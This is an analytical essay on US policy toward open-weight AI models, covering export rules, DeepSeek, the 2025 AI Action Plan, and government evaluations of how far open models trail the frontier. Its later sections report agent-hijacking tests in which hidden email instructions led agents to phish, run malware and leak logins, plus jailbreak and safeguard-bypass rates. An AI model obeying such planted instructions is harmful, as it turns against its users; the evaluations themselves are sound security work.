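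BIS could also expect most of the strongest models to stay closed without requiring it, because a laboratory that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model normally keeps the weights private. The export control would then protect those models from careless storage abroad.

This defence works less well if a company publishes a model at the frontier. Meta's strategy was to publish its models, and the rule would not have stopped it from releasing one trained with well over 10^26 operations. The PLA would have had the weights within hours. Under the preamble, the release would also have ended the control on every weaker closed model, so one company could have undone much of the protection for its competitors' weights. The benefits to everyone else might still have justified the release, but nobody in government would have weighed them against the military risk beforehand. A requirement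 to notify BIS a month before publishing such a model would have placed almost no burden on developers in January 2025, since no known open model had been trained with that much compute.

### The withdrawal in May 2025

BIS had given companies until May 15 to comply. On May 13 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind and replace the rule, and that BIS would not enforce it in the meantime. Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* (2025) reports that the administration said the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with other countries. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) lists the rule as defunct.

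The diplomatic complaint was that the rule sorted friendly countries into two groups and put Poland, a NATO member, in the lower one. The complaint about innovation applied mostly to the chip controls, which affected far more companies than the control on a few sets of closed weights. Neither complaint concerned the exemption for open models, which remained in effect after the rule was withdrawn because it was based on the older exclusion for published technology.

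So the administration removed a restriction on closed weights and changed nothing for open ones. The Commerce Department's June 2026 order on two Anthropic models went further than Biden's rule because it covered hosted access. According to Khawam, Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time and had to switch off both models for all customers.

### The substitution argument

In 2024 Meta had warned NTIA that other countries would supply open models if the United States restricted its own. Much of that warning came true when DeepSeek published R1's weights under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, including commercial use and modification. DeepSeek also described its training method, which had the model attempt problems with checkable answers and reinforced the successful attempts.

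The argument against withholding American open-weight models gained force on both military and commercial grounds. If the PLA can use R1, withholding a similar American model does little to limit what the PLA can do. A ministry or start-up abroad that wants to run a model on its own machines will turn to the Chinese one instead, and may keep using Chinese models once it has built its software around them.

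The strength of the military half of the argument depends mostly on the size of the American lead. If Chinese developers will match a US company's model in four months, blocking its publication delays the PLA by four months. If they would need two years, the delay is much more valuable, perhaps enough to justify losing some foreign users. If they already have a better model, blocking publication doesn't delay the PLA.

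In January 2025, DeepSeek's R1 outperformed the American open models of the time, at least in mathematics and programming, so the argument against restricting those models was very strong. But the best American closed models were still ahead, and publishing their weights would have given the PLA something it could not download from DeepSeek. The substitution argument therefore supports releasing models up to about the level of the best Chinese model, but not more advanced ones.

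Estimates of the American lead vary widely. The House select committee on China quoted an unnamed American AI executive who put it at about three months, not the eighteen that some in the industry claimed. In August 2026, Cheung and Wang reported in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that leading Chinese founders put their country roughly two years behind because it lacked computing power. The executive and the founders may have been measuring different things. A shortage of chips limits how many users a company can serve and how many experiments it can run, even when its best model scores nearly as well as an American one. The gap between models probably matters more for the PLA's purposes, since an army sorting intercepted messages doesn't need to serve millions of people.

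The commercial half of the argument is harder to test. R1 gave foreign developers a good alternative, but its release alone doesn't show how many would switch to it, or how many would have stayed with American models without restrictions. If the Chinese model is better and comes with fewer conditions than Llama, some will choose it whatever Washington does. Allowing American companies to publish their models keeps them in the competition but doesn't ensure that developers will want those models.

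The commercial half also assumes that Chinese companies will keep publishing their best work. Cheung and Wang describe Beijing's support for open weights as a deliberate response to China's shortage of computing power, partly because an open model gives Chinese chipmakers something to optimise their products for. But they see Beijing moving towards requiring security reviews for the most advanced models and keeping the most sensitive ones for use inside China. If that happens, a ministry in Manila could no longer get the best Chinese weights, and American restrictions would be less likely to send it to a Chinese supplier. The PLA would still have those weights, so American restrictions would deny it no more than before.

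### Did DeepSeek build on American models?

The substitution argument depends on Chinese developers being able to produce strong models without building on American ones. If they can't, R1 is not an independent substitute, and cutting off their access to American models might eventually leave China with weaker models.

The select committee made this case on April 16, 2025, in a report titled *DeepSeek Unmasked*. The press release announcing it, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (House Select Committee on China, 2025), describes the report as bipartisan and DeepSeek as a serious threat to national security. The committee concluded that DeepSeek had very probably used distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. OpenAI told the committee that DeepSeek employees had got around its safeguards to extract its models' reasoning, and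 had also used OpenAI models to grade answers and filter training data. OpenAI also noticed that R1's phrasing and patterns of reasoning were similar to those of its own models.

OpenAI's claim is credible because the company can see who uses its service. But OpenAI was also a competitor with an interest in explaining R1's success, and the committee didn't publish the underlying account records. Even if everything OpenAI said was true, we still wouldn't know how much worse R1 would have been without this help. DeepSeek had trained the large base model itself, and its published method gave the model a way to improve without copying anyone's reasoning.

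Distillation from OpenAI's models has little to do with open weights. Those models were closed, and the committee said DeepSeek reached them through accounts. To stop this, a company has to detect suspicious customers and limit what they can extract. Restricting Llama would not have helped, and neither would 4E091, because the rule did not restrict hosted access.

The BIS rule did account for distillation. If more than a tenth of a model's training operations used unpublished data from another closed model, the developer also had to count the operations used to train that other model. A small model distilled from a closed one trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would thus have counted as above the threshold. But this applied only to models that stayed closed, so a developer that distilled an American model and published the result, as DeepSeek allegedly did, had no obligation to BIS.

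The evidence that DeepSeek relied on American open weights is weaker. Alongside R1, it released six smaller models trained on R1's outputs, two built on Llama and four on Alibaba's Qwen. OpenAI thought DeepSeek had likely also used leading open models to generate training data, but did not specify that they were American. DeepSeek could have managed without Llama because it was already using Qwen for the same purpose.

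DeepSeek's dependence on American chips is much clearer. The committee cited an estimate by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis that the company had access to at least 60,000 Nvidia chips. About 50,000 were types that Nvidia could legally have sold to China at some point before the government tightened its controls, so the figure is better evidence of gaps in those controls than of smuggling. The figure also suggests that chips gave the United States more influence over DeepSeek than American open weights did.

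### Two responses in Congress

On January 29, nine days after R1 appeared, Senator Josh Hawley introduced the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025*, which sought to cut almost all ties between American and Chinese AI development (U.S. Senate, 2025). His office's press release, *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China*, quoted him on "cutting China off from American ingenuity".

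The bill would have banned imports of AI technology from China and exports to China of any technology or intellectual property that "could be used to contribute to" AI capabilities. It would also have barred Americans from doing AI research with Chinese companies or universities. Companies that broke the research ban would have faced fines of up to $100 million and individuals up to $1 million, and both would have lost federal contracts and grants.

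Hawley's bill included no exception for published weights. Its prohibition was separate from the existing export regulations, so a developer could not have assumed that those regulations' exclusion for published technology applied. Posting weights on a public website might have counted as exporting them to China, and downloading R1 might have counted as importing it. The Commerce Department would have had 90 days to write regulations, and could perhaps have narrowed the ban.

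Hawley's bill would have addressed the possibility that China was building on American work, but with serious drawbacks. An import ban could have stopped American researchers from examining R1's weights for flaws. It would have protected DeepSeek's American competitors at home but not abroad, where developers could still choose R1 and might no longer be able to get American weights. Gupta and Reddie (2025) argued in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation* that the bill risked stifling innovation and harming the technical dominance it was meant to protect. Hawley found no cosponsors, and LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2025) shows no progress beyond referral to the Judiciary Committee.

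The select committee's report was more targeted, though it sometimes blurred the difference between DeepSeek's app and its weights. It warned that the app sends Americans' data to China, which is a good reason not to enter sensitive information into it. But someone who runs the downloaded weights on a private server sends DeepSeek nothing. The committee's complaint about censorship applies to both the app and the weights, because some of the censorship comes from the app's filters and some from the model's training. CAISI later tested DeepSeek's models for this kind of bias.

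The committee recommended tighter controls on chips, including Nvidia's H20, and closer scrutiny of sales through countries such as Singapore. It wanted the government to set security standards that would help American developers prevent distillation and theft, and to stop federal agencies from buying or using Chinese models. It also asked BIS to define dangerous models by what they can do as well as by the number of operations used to train them, which might have given a later administration a basis for controlling weights. Four weeks later, the Trump administration abandoned the worldwide licence requirement for chips, which Biden's officials had designed to catch chips being diverted through third countries.

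None of the committee's recommendations on export controls and Chinese models would have required a licence to publish the weights of American models. It warned that China meant to win market share with cheap open models.

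## The 2025 AI Action Plan's case for American open models

On July 23, 2025, three months after the House select committee warned about cheap Chinese open models, the Trump administration published a national AI strategy, the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). The plan says the government should create "a supportive environment" for open models. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) led the work and drew on more than 10,000 public comments, according to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026). OSTP's director, Michael Kratsios, signed the plan with David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, and Marco Rubio, the national security adviser. The section on open models fills about one of the plan's 28 pages, with two paragraphs of argument and five recommendations.

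### Why open, and why American

The White House argues that start-ups can adapt open models to their needs without depending on a company that sells access to a closed one. It adds that many businesses and governments have sensitive data that they cannot send to such a company. It also argues that open models help academic research, because rigorous experiments often require a model's weights and training data. Meta and DeepSeek publish weights but keep their training data private, so this last argument really applies to the few fully open models, whose developers publish both.

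The White House's last argument concerns international competition. It says open models have "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards in academic research and in some areas of business. It therefore wants "leading open models founded on American values".

Only the argument about global standards requires the models to be American. The plan's other arguments also apply to Alibaba's Qwen, a Chinese model that start-ups were mostly building on, according to the AI researcher Nathan Lambert in Interconnects' *The White House's plan for open models & AI research*. A start-up that uses Qwen doesn't depend on a closed provider, a hospital can run it without sending its records anywhere, and a professor can study its weights. The White House gave no evidence for its claim about standards and did not explain how the United States would benefit.

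An open model could become a standard in roughly the way a programming language does. Developers write software that works with it, chipmakers tune their products for it, and researchers test new ideas on it. Newcomers then choose it because so many others already use it. American companies might then sell more chips and cloud services. But the US government would gain little control over the model's users, because nobody can withdraw published weights the way the government can cut off a country's access to American chips or a hosted model.

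Kratsios told ministers from Asia-Pacific countries in 2025 that open models could give them sovereignty, privacy and customisation, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026). Those benefits may be what attracts foreign governments to open models.

Anyone who holds the weights can also retrain the model and change its "American values." In February 2025, Perplexity, an American AI search company, retrained R1 to answer questions DeepSeek had trained it to avoid. A foreign government could alter an American model in the same way.

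The White House wrote that whether and how to release a model is "fundamentally up to the developer", and it made no exception for dangerous models. Lambert thought that leaving the decision to developers also explained why leading Western companies had published so few models, since doing so has little business value.

### Five recommendations

The longest recommendation is about the price of computing power. Renting 1,000 AI chips at a low price often requires a commitment of two or three years, according to Lambert. Suppose a university laboratory needs that many for six weeks to train a model. At two dollars an hour per chip, six weeks would cost about $2 million, but a two-year contract would cost about $35 million. The White House wanted agencies to help develop markets for computing like those for oil or wheat. The laboratory could then buy six weeks of computing at the current price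 in a spot market, or use a forward market to agree now on a price for computing it will need next year.

Two recommendations concern the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a pilot through which the National Science Foundation (NSF) and its partners give academics computing time, data and models. The White House wanted technology companies to contribute more to the pilot and NSF to turn it into a lasting operation. It also told OSTP to publish a new strategic plan for federal AI research and asked NTIA to bring people together to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt open models.

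A year earlier, NTIA had recommended that the government monitor open-weight models for dangers. The White House now gave NTIA the job of finding more users for these models, and did not assign the monitoring to any other agency.

These measures would help open models only indirectly. Cheaper short-term computing rentals would benefit a start-up with a closed model just as much, and the plan does not recommend paying companies to publish their weights. The plan cites governments' sensitive data as a reason to have open models, but it does not encourage federal agencies to use them, as FedScoop's *Open-source AI could provide ‘geostrategic value,’ Trump AI plan says* (2025) points out. Mark Surman, the president of Mozilla, had suggested in 2023 that government purchasing could give open-source AI the market it lacked. Whitney McNamara of the consultancy Beacon Global Strategies told FedScoop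 that the plan was the wrong place for a rule on agencies' use of open models because proprietary software suits plenty of cases.

### Chips, testing and exports

Elsewhere in the plan, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the White House takes foreign military power seriously and wants to deny adversaries advanced chips because the chips enable "novel military capabilities". It recommends ways of verifying where chips are, closer monitoring of countries that might pass them on, and new controls on the parts of chipmaking machines. If allies sell adversaries what American companies are barred from selling, it suggests using tariffs and other trade measures against those allies.

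CAISI was to test the most powerful models for their ability to help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. The White House reasoned that because the United States leads in AI, the dangers in American models are probably a preview of what adversaries will soon have. This resembles NTIA's policymaking runway, in which policymakers use closed models to anticipate the risks of open ones. The White House did not discuss whether adversaries would get these capabilities by training their own models, stealing American weights or downloading openly released ones, though each would call for a different response.

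The plan also didn't say what should happen if a model failed a test. In *The Opportunities and Risks of Trump's AI Action Plan*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, Jessica Brandt welcomed the testing but found it unclear what would follow if a model turned out to be capable of serious harm. This gap matters more for open-weight models than for hosted ones, which their developers can still switch off.

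The White House's main concern about Chinese models was Americans using them. It asked CAISI to check them for censorship, Communist Party talking points, backdoors and foreign influence. It also asked CAISI to compare American and foreign models and track adoption of the foreign ones.

The plan called for supplying allies with the "full AI technology stack", meaning hardware, models, software, applications and standards. The White House warned that countries unable to buy American AI would turn to America's rivals. It also wanted to stop adversaries from "free-riding on our innovation and investment". An adversary that downloads a free American model instead of paying to train its own is clearly free-riding, but the White House never connected the phrase with open weights.

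### No assessment of foreign military use

In the plan, the White House does not consider whether a foreign army might use American open weights, although a few passages address closely related subjects.

The 2025 AI Action Plan calls in its introduction for preventing American technology from being "misused or stolen by malicious actors" and for monitoring unforeseen risks. These concerns could cover the PLA's research on Llama, but the plan does not mention open models there or apply the concerns to them later.

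In its section on protecting American AI, the Action Plan says the government must balance the spread of advanced AI against national-security concerns, which was essentially NTIA's question. But the section's only recommendation is to help companies defend themselves against threats such as hackers and disloyal employees. Those defenses would not stop a foreign army from obtaining weights that a company has published.

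The White House also wanted the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence to regularly compare how far American and adversary security services had adopted AI. The stated purpose was to help American agencies adjust their own use of AI. The White House did not ask which models adversaries were using, though the comparison might well reveal that PLA units were using an American one.

The Action Plan also calls for agreements with groups of countries to control "the AI tech stack". These controls could in principle cover weights, since the White House counts models as part of the stack it wants to export. But the passage doesn't mention weights, and controlling them would be hard to reconcile with leaving release decisions to the developer.

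The plan's text does not show whether officials had concluded that the PLA would gain little, had accepted a known danger or had never considered the question, so it is not evidence that the military risk is small. Any intelligence assessment would probably be secret, but the White House could still have mentioned the issue publicly, as NTIA did.

The plan could have used the substitution argument, since the PLA could already download R1. But that argument only covers American models that are behind Chinese ones or roughly level with them, and the White House wanted American models to lead. If they did, officials would need a way to decide when a model was too useful to a foreign army to publish, and the plan doesn't include one.

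### Influence abroad in place of marginal risk

Both administrations left developers equally free to publish open models, but they differed in what they would have the government do about those models and in which questions they thought worth asking.

| | NTIA, July 2024 | Action Plan, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides on release | The developer, for the time being | The developer |
| Government's role | Monitor the risks and prepare to respond | Encourage open models and widen access to computing power |
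| Main question | How much risk does publication add? | Can American models become global standards? |
| Foreign military use | Lists possible uses, but calls the marginal risk unknown | Not discussed |
| Benefits abroad | Closer ties with partners, with little evidence | Worldwide adoption, with no evidence |
| Later restrictions | Possible if the risks sufficiently outweigh the benefits | Not mentioned for open weights |

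NTIA (2024) leaned toward openness, titling its press release "NTIA Supports Open Models to Promote AI Innovation". But it kept restriction as an option in case the evidence changed, whereas the White House treated the benefits of open models as established and did not discuss what might change its position.

An American open model far better than any Chinese one would be the most worrying kind of release under NTIA's test, because a foreign military couldn't get anything like it elsewhere. It would also be the most valuable kind under the White House's reasoning, because developers worldwide would want it. A mediocre American model would be fairly safe to publish, but hardly anyone would adopt it as a standard.

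An open model's marginal risk and its influence abroad tend to rise together, so a government that considers only one of them will misjudge the most important releases.

### Supporters, critics and the "two impulses"

Supporters liked the plan's confidence. American Action Forum's *AI Leadership Isn’t Won by Hiding the Ball* described the plan as a break with years of strict chip controls and scepticism towards open models, and agreed that the United States could not stay ahead just by restricting other countries' access. Daniel Castro, a technology-policy analyst, told FedScoop that backing open models was the "right call" because it would help American start-ups, spread American tools and give the United States more say over global norms.

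The plan broke less with Biden-era policy than some supporters thought. WorldECR (2025) reports that the analyst Martin Chorzempa contrasted the plan with Biden-era policies that leaned more on worldwide restrictions and closed models. That contrast is fair for chips, but Biden's officials had explicitly exempted open weights from their export rule, so Trump had no restriction on them to lift.

Chorzempa also described OpenAI's release of two open models in August 2025 as the kind of shift the plan was meant to encourage. The plan can't have had much influence on the release, since OpenAI had announced in March that it would publish an open model. According to the analysis quoted by WorldECR, models from Alibaba and DeepSeek still outperformed OpenAI's.

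Lambert thought the White House wanted more investment in open models "for the right reasons", but that the executive branch had few ways to provide it. Just Security also noted the executive branch's limited resources and influence in this area.

Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) described an opportunity for countries like the United Kingdom to build on American open models and develop their own industries. Kat Duffy, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, noted that India and the European Union were trying to depend less on both Chinese and American technology. Open weights may suit such governments better than anything else in the plan. But it is unclear how much influence the United States would gain if these governments used American weights to become more independent.

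Sebastian Mallaby, also writing for the Council, was more critical. He argued that Biden had tried to balance staying ahead of China, spreading AI through the economy and reducing its risks, while Trump was pursuing the first two at the expense of safety. He saw the support for open models as the clearest sign of this, and wrote that the administration was accepting more risk in exchange for faster adoption and a stronger position against China. That describes the policy's effect reasonably well, though the plan's text does not show that anyone weighed this tradeoff. Mallaby's examples of the risk were deepfakes and weapons built by "bad actors", and he did not discuss foreign armies.

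Semafor's *Trump’s AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) reported that unnamed members of the administration were concerned that China was benefiting from knowledge the United States shared. It also mentioned the Chinese military research on Llama and officials' unease about American start-ups using DeepSeek. In 2025 the Commerce Department considered blocking access to Chinese companies' open models, according to an Axios report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia, other tech giants caution against open-source AI ban in open letter* (2026). The plan does not reflect the disagreement over sharing American models.

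Michael Horowitz, another of the Council's experts, called the plan "a tale of two impulses within the administration". He praised both its support for open models and its security testing, which he saw as part of a long-standing bipartisan approach, but he worried that the White House hadn't specified funding for many of the plan's recommendations and was cutting scientific research at the same time.

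The Korea Economic Institute's *Trump's AI Action Plan Belies Contradictions Between Innovation and Security* (2025) describes an effort to spread American AI faster while tightening restrictions on what adversaries can get. These aims are compatible for chips and hosted models, because the seller can choose its customers and supply South Korea without supplying China. They conflict for open-weight models, because once a developer publishes the weights, users in either country can download them.

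One solution would be to let adversaries have the weights but deny them the chips to run large models at scale, which would fit the rest of the plan. But as Rush Doshi pointed out in the Council's collection, the administration had just reversed its ban on selling Nvidia's H20 chip to China. The H20 is well suited to running trained models, so these sales would make downloaded American weights more useful to a Chinese laboratory.

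### What the government had done by late 2026

By the Wilson Center's count, the administration had completed seven of the plan's 103 recommendations and partly carried out 54 by August 27, 2026. Nine were in progress, and the center could not verify the other 33 from public information.

The government had not created a market for computing power, but private companies had started on something similar. In August 2026, Nvidia and six financial institutions announced preliminary agreements to set up platforms for financing computing power, but these still needed final contracts.

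NAIRR made the most progress. NSF started the pilot in January 2024, under Biden, and by September 2026 it had served about 900 research teams and educators, according to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026). That month, the San Diego Supercomputer Center announced that NSF had awarded it $35 million over five years to set up a permanent operations centre. The centre will build a single website for users, train them, and coordinate the agencies and companies that supply resources.

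An average of $7 million a year can pay for this kind of coordination, but not for the chips needed to train a leading model. Lambert warned in 2025 that if NSF spread its computing power across all of academia, no single group would have enough to train a good model. The CREATE AI Act, which would establish NAIRR in law, passed the House Science Committee in 2024 and was before Congress again in 2025.

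In August 2025 NSF announced $75 million, and Nvidia $77 million, for the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) to build fully open models for scientists. This was the largest documented investment in open models, but it wasn't among the five recommendations. The House Science Committee described the project as consistent with the plan, though NSF must have been preparing an award of this size well before July. Lambert had co-written Ai2's submission to OSTP, so he was not a disinterested judge of the White House's support for open research.

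Ai2 listed MolmoPoint among the project's results in March 2026 on its page *NSF OMAI*. It had the project's new Nvidia computing system running by May, according to its *Open by design* (2026).

The $152 million award is a lot for academic research but not for a company competing at the frontier. Even at $10,000 each, DeepSeek's estimated 60,000 chips would cost $600 million, about four times the award.

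Less information is available on the new research strategy. OSTP asked for public comments in April 2025, before the Action Plan came out, and NITRD's *Comments received in Response To Request for Information* (2025) collects the replies. In January 2026, the House Science Committee could still cite only that request. In August, Stan wrote in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (2026) that OSTP still had to produce an AI plan. The Wilson Center's audit does not mention NTIA's work with small businesses.

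Stan also found that OSTP's new national-security technology strategy, which names fifteen critical technologies, never mentions open weights. OSTP cautioned that its lists were not comprehensive, so the omission doesn't prove the policy had changed. But it is strange if open models have the "geostrategic value" described in the plan that OSTP's director signed a year earlier.

The government made more progress on the security recommendations. CAISI published tests of several Chinese models, though the Wilson Center found no public record of how agencies used the results. The Commerce Department received 78 applications for its programme to export American AI, which covers models as well as chips and cloud services. By late August it had not announced which applications it would support.

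The administration continued to let developers decide whether to publish weights. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that in August 2026 the administration planned to exempt these models from its voluntary reviews. However, the best open-weight model in mid-2026 was probably still Chinese, so the administration had not achieved the lead it wanted.

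## What government testing of open-weight models has found

CAISI published its first evaluation of Chinese models two months after the Action Plan called for one. By September 2026 it had tested models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, all of which publish their weights. It has mostly tested Chinese models that Americans might use, whereas NTIA also wanted to know what foreign armies gain from American models.

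### DeepSeek in September 2025

CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, an update called R1-0528, and the newer V3.1) with four American models. Three of the American models are closed (OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini and Anthropic's Opus 4), and the fourth, OpenAI's gpt-oss, has open weights. CAISI used 19 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks. Some were public, and CAISI had built others with universities and federal agencies.

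The best American model beat V3.1 on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyberattack tasks, where the American model solved over 20 percent more. An American model also matched V3.1's performance across 13 benchmarks at an average cost 35 percent lower.

CAISI then tested how easily outsiders could misuse the models. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as an email. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on leading American models. In a simulated office, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on login details. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. The DeepSeek models also repeated four times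 as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, concluded that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". The hijacking result is a good reason for an American company to be careful about building an agent on R1. It would worry the PLA too, since an army that uses the model to sort intercepted messages is giving it text its enemies wrote. The jailbreak figure matters much less to anyone who holds the weights, because they can train the refusals away. CAISI made this point in its later report on Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which described jailbreak results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

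### Open models against open models

The headline comparison was between DeepSeek and the best American closed model. For a decision about publishing American weights, gpt-oss is the better comparison. CAISI published the relevant scores in December 2025 with its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from Moonshot. The table gives scores for five of the eight benchmarks, in percent.

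| Benchmark | GPT-5 (closed) | gpt-oss (American, open) | DeepSeek V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (exploiting known software flaws) | 65.6 | 42.2 | 36.7 | 50.5 |
| Cybench (security puzzles) | 73.5 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing real software) | 63.0 | 42.6 | 54.8 | 56.2 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 86.9 | 71.2 | 79.3 | 83.8 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 91.9 | 72.9 | 77.6 | 84.3 |

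DeepSeek's V3.1 outscored OpenAI's gpt-oss on six of the eight benchmarks but scored lower on the two cyber benchmarks. In the autumn of 2025, a foreign army could therefore get a better general model from DeepSeek than from OpenAI's open release, but perhaps not a better hacking assistant. Kimi K2 Thinking later overtook gpt-oss on one cyber benchmark and stayed behind on the other. CAISI described Kimi K2 Thinking as only a modest improvement on V3.1.

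The same evaluation includes some of the adoption data that both NTIA and the Action Plan lacked. In their first months on Hugging Face, Kimi K2 Thinking had a tenth as many downloads as R1 and less than a twentieth as many as gpt-oss. So gpt-oss had about twice R1's early downloads, or more, even though it trailed DeepSeek's current model on most tests. Downloads are a poor count of users, since one company's servers can fetch the same files many times. Still, these figures give some support to the White House's hope that developers abroad would adopt American open models.

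### From scores to months

In May 2026 CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. To get a figure in months, CAISI first had to combine scores from very different tests. It used item response theory, a method from educational testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability A, each task has a difficulty D, and the two determine the chance of success. On CAISI's scale, where 400 points multiply the odds by ten, the formula is:

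chance of success = 1 / (1 + 10^((D − A) / 400))

CAISI's software estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, giving equal weight to cyber, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. V4 Pro scored 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260, which means GPT-5.5 has an estimated 93 percent chance of solving a task that V4 Pro solves half the time. When CAISI plotted the abilities of the leading American and Chinese models over time, the American trend line was roughly eight months ahead. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was released about eight months earlier.

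CAISI found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. GPT-5.4 mini was the only American model CAISI found similar enough in price and ability to compare. In September, CAISI had found an American model cheaper than DeepSeek's best. The American price advantage seems to have gone, although the two comparisons involve different models and tests.

GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, was closer to the frontier. CAISI rated its overall capability as similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and its cyber capability as similar to that of Opus 4.6, from February 2026. The model refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but it refused none of CAISI's ten tasks that involved building working attacks on a web browser's software with no stated malicious intent.

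In July, CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). It scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, the same browser benchmark, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24 percent. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives an average of 76.2 percent for the top American models, which the institutes did not name. Those models could run code of their choice on the target in an average of 20 of 41 cases, while Kimi K3 could not in any. The institutes called the results preliminary, and they based Kimi K3's overall cyber rating on this benchmark alone.

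CAISI published an assessment of GLM-5.3 on September 17, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an analysis by Anthropic. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time and never got past those on Claude models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.3, but the government tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 are consistent with its results.

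CAISI switched off the outer safeguards on American closed models when it measured their capabilities, which is right if the aim is to find the limit of their abilities. But a hostile hacker with an ordinary account has to get past those safeguards, and might get more help from GLM-5.2 than from a stronger American model that blocks the request. The American models' lead in usable help is therefore probably smaller than their lead in capability.

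### The British estimate and two independent ones

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, has the best-documented estimate of the cyber gap, placing leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones. AISI's internal tests of models released between January and September 2025 had found a gap of six to ten months.

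In one of its two kinds of test, AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. The tasks ranged from beginner level to problems for people with over ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched a model released five months earlier.

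The other kind was the cyber range, a simulated network that the model has to break into by itself. The main one, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path that AISI thinks would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier. AISI considered the ranges weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, and they had no defenders trying to stop the attack.

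The open models were much cheaper to run. A full-length attempt on a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus, though repeated attempts won't help if the model always gets stuck at the same step.

In late October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* on a comparison by Epoch AI, a research group outside government that combines cyber benchmarks into a single index. GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). Mantell and Stewart estimated that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind, but cautioned that some scores rest on only a few tests.

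*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used an index of general ability and found a much shorter lag. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on November 4, matched a closed model that had been available for 64 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind closed models when its weights came out on December 1. That put the American open-weight leader roughly three months behind the Chinese one.

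AISI has since tested Kimi K3.1 Pro on new ranges with stronger defences. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) places it level with an Anthropic model from June, about five months before Kimi's weights came out. AISI concluded that the gap had stayed roughly the same since July.

| Tester and date | Open-weight model | What the tests covered | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
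| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five domains | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | All domains | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Separate cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
| Mantell and Stewart, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber index | 6–7 months |
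| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General index | 64 days at release |
| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Simulated networks | About 5 months |

### Why the estimates differ

Kimi K3.1 Pro was two months behind the frontier on one measure and five months behind on another. Both figures can be right, because a model can be close to the frontier in some subjects and far behind in others. In CAISI's tests, V4 Pro scored 96 percent on one mathematics benchmark, compared with 99 percent for GPT-5.5, but only 32 percent on a cyber benchmark, compared with 71 percent. If CAISI had given mathematics more weight, V4 Pro would have appeared only a few months behind.

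Long tasks also magnify small differences in reliability. If all 32 steps of "The Last Ones" were equally hard and a model couldn't retry, a 99 percent success rate at each step would give it about a 72 percent chance of finishing. A 93 percent success rate would give it about a 10 percent chance. The institutes observed similar rates. The best closed model finished the range in seven of ten attempts, and Kimi K3 finished it in one. Real steps vary in difficulty, though, and AISI could not tell whether the open models got stuck because they lacked hacking skill or because they lost track of a long plan.

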